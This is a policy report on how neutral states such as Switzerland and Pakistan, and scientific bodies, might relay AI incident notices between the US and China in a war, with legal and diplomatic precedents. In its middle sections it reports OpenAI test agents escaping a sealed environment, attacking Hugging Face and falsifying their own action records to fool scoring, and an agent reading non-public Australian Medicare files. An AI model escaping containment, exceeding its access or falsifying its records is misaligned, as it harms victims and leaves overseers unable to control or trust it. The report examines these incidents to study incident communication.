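# Third Countries and International AI Bodies as Intermediaries in a US–China War

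## AI risk warnings between countries at war: background

Governments at war usually stay in some form of contact, because they have to arrange prisoner exchanges, safe passage for aid and eventually an end to the fighting. Once their embassies have closed, they often communicate through an intermediary, such as a neutral government or the Red Cross. AI may give them a new subject to discuss. If the United States and China fought a war, most likely over Taiwan (the self-governing island that Beijing claims and Washington arms), both would keep running very capable AI systems in their armed forces and in ordinary companies, and some of those systems would fail. A failure that affected the other country could look just like an attack, and the two governments might then badly need to explain themselves to each other.

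War would narrow the already limited routes for passing on warnings about AI risks. Embassies would shrink or close, official talks would stop, and scientists would no longer travel to each other's conferences. In September 2026, Xiao, writing from a security-studies centre at Tsinghua University, reported that American and Chinese researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and that the two governments had held no official dialogue on AI since May 2024 (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Later that month, the White House announced a direct line for AI incidents (Khaleej Times, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). Nobody can say whether that line would still work once war began, which is why there is interest in whether a third country, a body of scientists or a network of government testing institutes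 could carry the warnings.

### Four kinds of information

"AI risk information" covers messages that have little in common once a war is on. It helps to split them up:

1. An incident notice: a short, urgent message telling another government what an AI system has done and whether anyone intended it. ("This intrusion was a malfunction, not an attack.")
2. A technical warning about a hazard in a model or in a method of building models.
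3. Safety know-how, such as ways to test a model before its release.
4. A proposal for mutual limits on what both sides do with AI.

Incident notices have to travel faster than other warnings. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) describes a scenario in which a civilian AI system starts trying to get into critical infrastructure, and Washington and Beijing might have only minutes to act together. A slower failure might leave hours. Either way, the notice must arrive before the other side has decided how to respond. Even a notice of a few lines with no engineering detail reveals that a system has failed, roughly where, and perhaps that the sender's software was inside a network the enemy had thought closed. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) considers what American and Chinese experts could discuss without leaking secrets in unofficial dialogues, where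 people speak only for themselves. One concern it raises is that a country that admits to fragile AI in its critical infrastructure shows its rivals what to aim at, and in wartime an enemy could use that information to choose targets.

Technical warnings, such as a laboratory's warning that a certain training method makes models conceal what they are doing, can usually wait days or weeks because the hazard does not occur at a fixed time. But they can reveal sensitive information. A convincing warning about a dangerous capability has to describe it, and a good enough description helps the reader build it. Guest and Williams call this proliferation. They also identify "unintended capabilities disclosure", the spread of information about how good a country's AI is when its government would rather keep that secret. A rival that learns this can prepare for the country's strengths, and may also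 act more boldly because it is no longer guessing.

Even a public warning can be seen as a hostile move. When China's national vulnerability database listed what it described as a backdoor in Claude, the American company Anthropic's model, the Chinese firm Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. Xiao treats both this episode and American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment as symptoms of mutual distrust.

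Safety know-how is the least urgent of the four and the least secret, since researchers publish much of it anyway. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged both countries in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) to publish their latest work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) and on keeping control of models. It added that the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because a rival's uncontrolled model endangers everyone. That argument was made for peacetime and is harder to sustain in war. Guest and Williams point to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to steer its behaviour. It makes a model safer but also more useful to its owner. Safety research that stopped an enemy's drones from misbehaving would likewise make them better weapons.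 Guest and Williams suggest keeping to safety topics that add little to capability, such as spotting when a system has begun to behave abnormally. A defence ministry at war seems unlikely to accept even that distinction, though it might allow the publication of work that was already close to public.

Proposals for mutual limits take weeks to negotiate at best, and more often months. The US and China already have some common ground. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents, collected in April 2024, and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk it tracked except privacy. In November 2026, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part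 in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

An offer of mutual limits on AI shows the enemy what the sender fears, and possibly where it thinks it is losing, even if it contains no technical secrets. Limits also depend on each side believing that the other will keep them. Even in peacetime, in September 2026, Bessent dismissed a pause in AI development, arguing that China would not pause.

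### The Hugging Face incident

Of the four, the incident notice is the one with a concrete recent example. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was measuring how well some of its models could hack, in a test meant to be sealed off from the internet. The models were working as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that they counted 1,200 agents exchanging messages with one another, 700 of which joined the attack.

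Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that it had found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company also said it did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI had attacked it, but nobody said publicly whose AI it was for another five days (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI found evidence on 20 July, about a week after the peak, that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly the next day, calling the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" in a statement it has since updated several times (OpenAI, 2026).

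Accounts differ somewhat on how OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On Willison's reading, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's statement credits its own security team with noticing the odd activity, while Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites sources who told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after someone had alerted the FBI. If Willison is right, OpenAI learned of its role by talking to its victim. An American laboratory and a Chinese victim could not simply contact each other like this during a war.

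The agents had also falsified the records of their own actions to fool the software scoring the test. A government that had to prove its AI had acted by accident would use such records first.

News of the breach reached the US government by no fixed route. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. On 23 July The National (2026) still could not establish whether anyone had notified the White House or the federal cybersecurity agencies, and the FBI declined to comment. A White House official did tell Reuters that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*. Several American states require AI companies to report serious incidents, but lawyers writing for LawAI, a research institute, concluded that those laws arguably did not apply to this breach.

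OpenAI and Hugging Face both had their headquarters in the United States, which kept the matter domestic. The security writer Bruce Schneier, who had peacetime in mind, asked his readers to imagine the same break-in by a Chinese company's model. "This would be an international crisis," he wrote in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

A second case from the same summer did cross a border, and it went worse, even between allies. In June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and read files that were not public. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the agent first got in, by email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, according to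 Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes documents, later tabled in parliament by the Australian government, which show that another nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cyber coordinator heard about it. OpenAI took weeks to find the breach and weeks more to report it. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email in its inbox for security tip-offs and began to confirm the flaw only after the weekend. These delays occurred without hostility or cut cables, and a war would add others.

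### Who could carry a message

A third country here means any state other than the United States and China. Its stance on the war matters a good deal. A neutral state takes no part in the war and accepts certain legal duties. An allied state has sided with one belligerent, by treaty or in practice, even if it sends no troops. An undecided state has done neither, and may be trying to delay the choice. A country can move from one group to another during the war, sometimes under pressure from a belligerent.

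Third parties can also play different roles. Diplomats use the term "good offices" for help that lets adversaries communicate, such as providing a venue or passing messages. A relay only carries messages, while a mediator proposes terms of its own. A protecting power has the more specialised role of formally looking after one belligerent's interests in the other's territory. An incident notice needs only a relay, provided it is quick. A proposal for mutual limits may well need a mediator, because each side will distrust the other's drafts. A technical warning needs an intermediary that understands it well enough to tell the receiver whether to worry. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where the people who know most about AI failures work in companies and universities, while governments have the power to handle a crisis. An embassy that passes notes has the same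 gap, since it has official standing but usually lacks technical expertise.

The candidate intermediaries differ in their ties to the United States and China. Switzerland is traditionally neutral, and Geneva hosted the official US–China talks on AI in May 2024. Singapore does a lot of business with both countries and has close defence ties with the United States but no alliance treaty. The United Kingdom is an American ally whose AI Security Institute has tested frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), including one of the OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

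The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) consists of 40 experts who assess evidence for the United Nations. The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on the risks of advanced AI, written by a large group of specialists from many countries. Xiao uses its classification of risks as a possible agenda for US–China talks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) links AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

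And the two belligerents might do without any of these, if their own line stayed open.

### Blockade, limited war, general war

A war over Taiwan could take many forms. The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War, so how much contact between them would survive can only be inferred. Three levels of contact are enough for this analysis.

In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft stop traffic to and from Taiwan, and the United States tries to get supplies through while both avoid firing on each other. Lawyers traditionally treat a blockade as an act of war, but neither government would have to treat it as one. Embassies would probably stay open with fewer staff, and the presidents could still telephone each other. Contact would depend on the other side answering, and Ruhl notes that Beijing ignored the existing crisis lines during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese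 spy balloon. An incident notice could also do the most good during a blockade. If an AI agent shut down a port's computers then, the other side could easily mistake it for the first attack of a war.

Limited war means that American and Chinese forces are fighting in and around Taiwan while both governments refrain from attacking each other's cities and nuclear forces. Countries at war sometimes keep their embassies open. India and Pakistan did so while they fought over Kargil in 1999, but Ukraine broke off relations with Russia on the first day of the 2022 invasion. Washington and Beijing might well keep some line of communication open, because both would want the war to stay limited. Exchanges of AI safety knowledge would probably stop, since any scientist who took part would risk prosecution at home. Incident notices would now have a narrower purpose. If an American AI system struck a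 power grid on the Chinese mainland, for example, the notice would have to persuade Beijing that the strike was a mistake and that Washington had not decided to abandon its restraint.

In a general war, the United States and China would attack each other's territory, satellites, undersea cables and computer networks, and nuclear use would be a real possibility. Embassies would close. Direct lines between the governments might fail physically, or keep working while neither side trusted the messages. Both sides would press third countries to cut off the other. Neither would send a notice about an ordinary intrusion, since each would expect intrusions every day. A notice might still be justified for an event that neither government wants under any circumstances, such as an AI system interfering with nuclear command or an AI system that its own operators can no longer stop.

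### What the hotline proposals assume

Most published proposals for AI hotlines are designed for peacetime, or for a crisis that both governments are trying to contain. Ruhl's is the most detailed. He models it on the 1963 agreement that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline and a 1971 agreement in which the two superpowers promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons. Besides the rogue civilian system, he describes an American drone that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart that nobody had ordered the drone's actions. In both scenarios the two countries are rivals but are not fighting. His proposal comes closest to war when he discusses how AI could speed up combat until humans lose control of events, but he wants the hotline to prevent that. The Center for American Progress proposed that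 ministers agree to an "AI red phone" at a meeting in September 2026. Xiao would begin more modestly, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts on the line that the two governments have agreed to build. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster that both countries would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The Hugging Face and Medicare cases support his first point. He thought the channel could stay useful in periods of heightened tension, depending on how well it protected sensitive information, but he did not say whether it would work during a war.

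The Cold War model has the same limit. Ruhl lists occasions when leaders used the Washington–Moscow hotline, including the Six-Day War of 1967 and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case the superpowers were on opposite sides but were not fighting each other.

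## The case for a neutral state as messenger

Neutral messengers, unlike hotlines, have long been used between countries at war. Switzerland has passed notes between the United States and Iran since 1980, and it kept the channel open during the bombing when they went to war in 2026. The case for sending AI warnings through a third country rests largely on this record. The law already exists, both Washington and Beijing know it, and the diplomats who run the service expect to work in wartime.

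*Good offices* (2021), by the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), argues that countries that break off relations also stop talking, and that just keeping a channel open can help prevent a conflict from getting worse. Switzerland acts only if all the parties agree. In Swissinfo's *How ‘messenger’ Switzerland deals with the US and Iran*, the ministry adds that the country belongs to no power bloc and has no hidden agenda.

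A messenger's limited role suits an incident notice. Philippe Welti, a former Swiss ambassador to Iran, told Swissinfo that a messenger needs a connection that works at every hour, complete confidentiality, and loyalty to the text. "Nothing of me should be in the message," he said. A government whose AI has just shut down an enemy's port would want this kind of messenger, because it needs a short text to reach someone senior, unchanged and out of public view.

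A messenger also lets leaders communicate without appearing to. When the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran's supreme leader promised harsh retaliation and President Trump threatened new targets. Welti (2026) argues in the opinion piece *Switzerland’s former ambassador to Iran* that both governments must have been sending calmer messages through the Swiss at the same time. A president who could not risk being seen telephoning Beijing during a war might still let a Swiss ambassador deliver a written message.

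### What the law allows

Articles 45 and 46 of the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961) set out rules on protecting powers. Article 45 applies when two states break off relations, or when one recalls its embassy, even temporarily. The host must then respect and protect the embassy's premises, property and archives, "even in case of armed conflict". The departing state may ask a third state acceptable to the host to look after its building, interests and citizens. Under Article 46, a state with no embassy in a capital may ask one that has an embassy there to protect its interests temporarily, if the host consents beforehand.

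Neither article mentions carrying messages, so much depends on what the three governments put in writing. EDA's *Fremde Interessen* (2008), a legal opinion the ministry's lawyers completed in 2007, explains that the treaty gives only a rough outline and that the host can help set the limits of the protecting power's role. The protecting power acts in the name of the state it represents and can claim only the rights that state's own embassy would have had. The opinion concludes that a protecting power has no real mediating function.

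An American embassy in Beijing could deliver a note about a malfunctioning AI system, so a Swiss diplomat representing American interests there could deliver one too, without a new treaty. But a protecting power could not use the same mandate to propose limits on military AI or to vouch for the truth of the note. Switzerland mediates in other conflicts as a separate service that needs its own agreement.

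The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give protecting powers another task. Article 9 of the Fourth Convention, which the US State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* quotes, requires the warring parties to apply the convention "with the cooperation and under the scrutiny" of protecting powers. The protecting powers may send delegates to check, for instance, on the treatment of prisoners and civilians. EDA's lawyers call this the Geneva mandate, as distinct from the Vienna mandate for diplomatic and consular work. It has clearly required separate consent from both warring states and the protecting power since an additional protocol of 1977, if not before.

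Governments have almost never used the Geneva mandate. The legal opinion found only one partial Swiss case since 1949, in the Suez war of 1956, and no Geneva mandate in force anywhere in 2007. When India and Pakistan fought in 1971, India insisted it had agreed only to the Vienna mandate. During the Falklands war, Argentina did not reply to a Swiss request to exercise the Geneva mandate. The International Committee of the Red Cross does most of this humanitarian work.

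The lawyers list several reasons why governments hold back from naming protecting powers. Many wars are short, some governments refuse to admit that an armed conflict exists, and neutral states that both sides will accept are hard to find. Other governments fear that naming a protecting power would amount to recognising the enemy as a state. This fear would matter over Taiwan, because Beijing would surely refuse any formal arrangement that treated Taipei as a government with interests to protect. The same problem would not arise with a messenger to Washington, since Beijing recognises the United States. A Geneva mandate would cover AI failures only where they harmed people the conventions protect, such as prisoners of war. Notices of other incidents would have to be sent under the Vienna mandate.

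Arranging for a neutral state to represent one country in another takes several steps. When Iran and Saudi Arabia asked for Swiss representation, both accepted the mandate, the Swiss government approved it in October 2017, and diplomats then signed agreements in Riyadh and Tehran, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Good offices*. Either side can stop the process, as Russia did in 2022 when it refused to let Switzerland represent Ukraine.

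The process can also be slow. The United States broke with Iran in April 1980, and FDFA's *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Iran* dates the Swiss mandate to 21 May. FDFA's *Switzerland represents US interests in Iran since 1980* gives dates for more recent cases. Mexico broke off relations with Ecuador on 5 April 2024, and Switzerland took over in June. Ecuador and Venezuela broke off relations that July, and Switzerland began representing Ecuador in Caracas on 19 December. According to the magazine Swiss Review, Russia and Georgia needed "protracted negotiations" after the war of August 2008 and agreed only around the end of the year.

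Those are gaps of one to five months, and the first weeks of a war over Taiwan could be the most dangerous. Faster arrangements are possible. Switzerland had its mandate from India and Pakistan when the crisis of 1971 broke out. But the United States and China still have embassies in each other's capitals, so neither has needed a protecting power there. If they want one from the first day of a war, they would have to settle the terms in peacetime.

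### How a note travels

Newspapers pieced together the best public description of the Swiss channel from officials in several countries after the killing of Soleimani on 3 January 2020. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that an American message arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room of the Swiss mission in Tehran. The machine is on a secure government network linking the embassy to the foreign ministry in Bern and the Swiss embassy in Washington. Only the most senior officials hold the key cards, according to *US government uses Swiss diplomatic network to communicate with Iran* (2020), an article on a blog about government communications.

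The Swiss ambassador, Markus Leitner, hand-delivered the message to Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, in the early hours of the morning, according to The Times of Israel's *Swiss back channel helped defuse US-Iran tensions after Soleimani strike*. Zarif called the US secretary of state a bully, but two days later he telephoned Leitner with a more restrained reply.

Iran then fired missiles at an American base and sent a message back to the United States. Asia Business Daily's *US and Iran Reverse Crisis Through Secret Messages via Swiss Embassy*, citing *The New York Times*, describes an encrypted fax from the Swiss embassy in Tehran to its counterpart in Washington and to Brian Hook, the State Department's envoy for Iran. The fax said that the strike was retaliation for the killing of Soleimani and that Iran would take no further action.

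This is the closest recorded precedent for an incident notice. A government told its enemy what it had just done and what it did not intend to do next, and the enemy got the text in time to hold back. Notifying an enemy about a runaway AI system would be harder. Everyone knew who had fired the missiles and on whose orders, but the sender of an AI notice would have to explain an event that nobody ordered, perhaps before the victim knew who was responsible.

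American officials praised the service. "Their system is like a light that never turns off," one of them told the *Journal*. But the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars, described Washington and Tehran as having "no effective communication channel" in a paper that covers the same crisis and proposes a hotline between them. It counted three occasions in 2019 and 2020 when the two countries came to the brink of war, all while the Swiss mandate was in force.

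A neutral state can also deliver a message that achieves nothing. In 2003, weeks after the invasion of Iraq, the Swiss ambassador in Tehran faxed Washington an Iranian offer to negotiate on everything from the nuclear programme to Israel. According to Frontline's *The "Grand Bargain" Fax*, the State Department doubted that Iran's reformist government could deliver what it offered, and the White House saw no need to negotiate. An official told the *Financial Times* that Washington had rebuked the Swiss ministry for overstepping its mandate, according to Arms Control Wonk (2006). A messenger risks its reputation when it seems to be promoting a proposal, so passing on a notice that only reports an incident is safer in that respect.

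Beijing would have its own reason for caution. For decades many governments bought cipher machines from a Swiss company, Crypto AG, which the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned from 1970. The CIA kept the company until 2018. The Swiss government got secure machines from Crypto AG, but in November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that a competitor, Omnisec, had sold weakened devices to Swiss federal agencies.

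This might not matter much for the notices themselves, since Washington would send or receive every one. But a Swiss ambassador in Beijing would also report home on whom he had met and how worried they looked, and China would want to be sure that only Bern could read those reports.

### The US–Iran war of 2026

Omani negotiators carried proposals between American and Iranian delegations in Geneva on 26 February 2026, in a third round of indirect talks on Iran's nuclear programme. Two days later the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Iran hit back at targets around the Gulf, and Qatar, an experienced mediator in the region, declined to mediate while under Iranian attack.

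On 11 March Switzerland closed its embassy in Tehran because of the danger. Ambassador Olivier Bangerter and the five remaining Swiss staff left the country by land. The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*, an AFP report, quotes the ministry as saying it could exercise the mandate "independently of geographical location". The ministry did not say how, but Bern is an obvious place, since the United States and Iran both have embassies there. A small Swiss team was back in Tehran by 24 April, with both governments' agreement. Swissinfo's *Switzerland begins gradual reopening of embassy in Iran* reported that the channel had stayed open in the meantime.

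By the ministry's own account, the channel survived six weeks without an embassy. Nobody outside the three governments knows how much it carried. Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* (2026) reported in March that Swiss politicians were already arguing about the mandate's value. Gerhard Pfister, a member of parliament for the Centre Party, called it superfluous now that war had begun. Roland Rino Büchel of the Swiss People's Party thought people overstated its importance and that the work was mostly consular. He expected Switzerland to play little part until the fighting eased, when it could again be "a platform".

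Pakistan carried the messages that led to the US–Iran ceasefire. Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif offered on 24 March to facilitate talks, and Islamabad confirmed that month that it was passing messages between the two governments (Arab News, *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?*, 2026). Both governments received a proposal through Pakistan on 6 April. *How we got here*, in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, describes Field Marshal Asim Munir, the head of Pakistan's armed forces, speaking by phone through the night with Vice President JD Vance, the American envoy Steve Witkoff and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi.

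Trump had threatened devastating strikes unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz by 8 pm Washington time on 7 April. Neither side wanted to move first, so Pakistan suggested that both move at once, with a two-week halt to the bombing in exchange for two weeks of safe passage through the strait. The ceasefire came about 90 minutes before the deadline.

According to TRT World, Turkey's state broadcaster, the Pakistanis used WhatsApp with the Iranians and Signal with the Americans, and mostly bypassed the embassies in Islamabad. The report relies heavily on one well-connected commentator in Islamabad, Baqir Sajjad Syed, who described the method as rapid and deniable.

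### Why Pakistan and not Switzerland

Munir could reach the people making the decisions. TRT World reports that Trump and Vance spoke to him directly at critical moments, and that Trump had become unusually friendly with Pakistan's leaders. A Swiss ambassador normally delivers a note to a foreign ministry, whose officials must then take it to whoever decides. *How Pakistan Mediated an End to the US-Iran War* (Mehmood, 2026), an opinion piece, attributes Pakistan's success to being close enough to Washington to deliver messages and clean enough for Iran to accept them. Pakistan also has a long border with Iran and a lot to lose from a wider war.

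Pakistan also had a formal role. Swissinfo notes that it represents Iran's interests in the United States, so each side already had a protecting power, and Pakistan had the better contacts of the two.

Pakistan was also better suited to the job because the two sides needed somebody to suggest terms. As the legal opinion explains, the Swiss mandate in Tehran does not include that power. A Swiss diplomat who came up with the two-week formula while speaking for the United States would have been overstepping, and Washington made a similar complaint in 2003. Switzerland could have offered to mediate separately, but by then Pakistan was already doing so.

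Welti, who prefers the Swiss method, points to a weakness in the Pakistani one. The mediators struggled to get both sides to agree on exactly what the ceasefire covered. Sharif announced that it included Lebanon, and the Israeli prime minister then said it did not. A ceasefire can survive some vagueness, because the parties can keep arguing about the terms while the fighting is paused. But if a notice about an AI system left it unclear which networks the system had entered, the other side could switch off the wrong ones or retaliate.

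Iran and the United States were bargaining in the 2026 war, so Pakistan's role is a better precedent for proposing mutual limits on AI than for giving notice of an AI incident. The better precedent for an incident notice is the exchange of January 2020, when a few careful sentences carried by the Swiss were enough. The two roles can coexist, as they did in 2026, when one country kept a formal channel open while another handled the bargaining by telephone, and both were useful to Washington and Tehran.

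Switzerland did get its platform back. On 14 June, Iran and the United States announced a 14-point memorandum, which Trump and President Masoud Pezeshkian signed electronically. Negotiators were to meet on 19 June at Bürgenstock, a Swiss mountain resort, to discuss how to carry it out. According to Anadolu Agency's *İsviçre, ABD-İran mutabakatı görüşmelerini kolaylaştırmak için güvenilir bir ortam sağlamaya devam ediyor*, the meeting fell through, but diplomats from several countries stayed on and the Swiss kept the venue ready. Within days, Swissinfo's *Swiss foreign minister meets Iranian counterpart* (2026) reported that Araghchi had met the Swiss minister, Ignazio Cassis, ahead of the talks. On 25 June, Swissinfo's *US says technical talks with Iran to take place in Switzerland* (2026) reported Washington's statement that the talks would continue in Switzerland.

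### Switzerland and Singapore as hosts on AI

Switzerland has so far hosted US–China talks on AI but has not carried messages between the two governments. At the Geneva talks on 14 May 2024, the Americans raised concerns about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. Washington and Beijing then published separate accounts and issued no joint statement. Switzerland provided a quiet venue in a city where both countries already keep large diplomatic missions.

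Switzerland also plans to host the next global AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. These summits bring together ministers, company heads and researchers. They could be a good occasion to ask Washington and Beijing to agree in advance on how a wartime notice would be relayed, though no summit staff would remain on duty afterward to relay it.

Singapore's leaders have said for years that they do not want to choose between the United States and China, and that small countries do best when large ones keep talking. Singapore has hosted politically sensitive meetings, including those between Xi Jinping and Taiwan's president Ma Ying-jeou in 2015 and between Trump and North Korea's leader Kim Jong Un in 2018. Unlike Switzerland, it has no tradition of serving as a protecting power, and its defence ties with the United States would count against it in Beijing.

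On AI, however, Singapore has been more involved in the substance. In April 2025 its government brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, and the meeting produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, from universities and research bodies including MIT, Stanford, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from several countries' AI safety institutes. They endorsed the document as specialists, so it does not bind Washington or Beijing.

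The document sorts safety research into ways to assess a system's risks, ways to build one that behaves as intended, and ways to monitor it and intervene after release. It also argues that rivals can share some of this work without losing an advantage, as competing aircraft makers do when they exchange safety information. A war would make that comparison hard to sustain. A common vocabulary might last, along with a list of people in both countries who had used it together in person. Singapore could build on this because it has its own AI safety institute, which belongs to the Network.

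### An incident notice on the Swiss route

Suppose that the war is limited but the embassies have closed, and Switzerland represents American interests in Beijing. An American AI agent, built to look for weaknesses in networks, escapes its test environment and cuts power to part of a Chinese port city. Washington wants to tell Beijing that nobody ordered this. The notice would go roughly as follows.

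1. American officials establish that the agent was theirs and decide to say so. This took OpenAI about a week in the Hugging Face case, and no messenger can shorten it.
2. The State Department gives the text to the Swiss embassy in Washington, or sends it through its own embassy in Bern, which is how most consular business with Tehran has gone.
3. The Swiss encrypt it and send it through Bern to their embassy in Beijing. This should take minutes if someone is on duty in all three places.
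4. The Swiss ambassador asks to see someone at the Chinese foreign ministry. At 3 pm in Washington in summer it is 9 pm in Bern and 3 am in Beijing.
5. The foreign ministry takes the note to the military, the leadership and the engineers who are trying to restore the power.
6. Beijing's questions come back by the same route.

Judging by 2020, the first message could take a few hours to deliver and a considered reply could take a couple of days. That might be fast enough for a blackout that has already happened, but it would be far too slow for Ruhl's scenario of a rogue civilian system.

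The route includes the foreign ministry because Article 41 of the Vienna Convention requires an embassy to conduct its official business with the host's foreign ministry "or such other ministry as may be agreed". That exception would let China use the agreement that sets up the mandate to name an agency that handles cyber incidents, and the Swiss could then deliver AI notices there directly. This would remove a step, but Beijing would have to want it.

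Even with a faster route, nobody between the American engineers and the Chinese ones could read the note as an engineer would. The first questions from the port would be technical, such as which model it was, what passwords it obtained, and whether it left copies of itself behind. The Swiss ambassador could not answer them, and under Welti's rule he should not try. He could not judge the evidence either. If Washington attached the agent's logs to show that it had acted alone, someone would have to know that OpenAI's agents had falsified their own logs.

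Switzerland has people who could do this work, but they are at its two federal institutes of technology, in Zurich and Lausanne, which train large AI models. The mandates on the foreign ministry's list consist of consular and diplomatic tasks. A few engineers with security clearance, based in Bern, could check that each note answered the obvious questions before it was sent, and could explain it to the recipients by telephone. The ministry would have to keep them apart from the couriers, or Beijing might wonder whether the Swiss were editing American messages.

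The belligerents could also supply the expertise themselves. Russia and Georgia keep their own staff in each other's capitals under Swiss protection, and the United States and Cuba began a similar arrangement in 1977. An American interests section in wartime Beijing could in principle include a specialist in AI failures, with a Chinese counterpart in Washington. Both could put questions to their own laboratories without waiting for a diplomat to explain the technical details. Each host would see such a person as a possible spy, however, and the Vienna Convention does not allow the arrangement without the host's consent.

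## The case for scientists and international scientific panels

Scientists could explain a fault in an AI system to the people who have to fix it, whereas a Swiss ambassador could deliver a warning without understanding it. No foreign ministry has to receive scientists, but the strongest argument for relying on them is that they may not need to be received. Once a researcher publishes a finding, officials and engineers in Washington and Beijing can read it on the same day. Neither government has to ask for it, receive a messenger or admit to being in touch with the enemy.

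Readers can also check a published finding, which they cannot do with a diplomatic note. If an American laboratory published an experiment showing that a common training method makes models hide what they are doing, engineers in Shanghai could run the same test on their own models without having to decide whether the Americans are honest.

In 1983, during the Cold War, American researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to freeze much of the northern hemisphere. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, ran their own climate model that year and got a broadly similar result. Other researchers soon argued publicly that the first estimates were too severe. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the work of both countries' scientists had pushed him towards disarmament.

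The superpowers were not at war in 1983, but research has also passed between countries that were. In August 1940, with Britain and Germany at war, *The Lancet* published the first Oxford experiments on penicillin in mice, and by 1943 a German medical journal was reviewing the Allied work. American nuclear physicists, by contrast, began withholding their papers on fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that the absence of such papers from foreign journals was a sign of secret work on a bomb.

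A safety researcher might see a paper on why models deceive their testers as something to share, like medical research, while a general might see it as weapons research to keep secret. The military would also have more control over such work than it had over fission research in 1940, because so few organisations do it. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and governments mostly see the safety tests that developers choose to share. A company would probably hold the first evidence of a new hazard, and a government at war could order it to keep that evidence secret.

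### How the UN panel came about

A scientific panel collects research that others have published, judges how much of it is sound and puts the result in a form that officials can use. Two international bodies do this for AI, and the United Nations set up one of them.

UN members agreed to create the panel in 2024, as part of a wider agreement on digital policy. The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. Under the resolution, the panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must write one summary report a year that is useful to policymakers but doesn't tell them what to do. It may also update governments up to twice a year, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy.

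The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do about the panel's findings. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) notes that the UN convened all 193 member states for the Dialogue's first session. They met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, put forward 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, after three UN bodies with an interest in technology had reviewed them. The General Assembly approved his list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, complained that the selection had not been transparent. She said Washington would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.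 The members' terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington.

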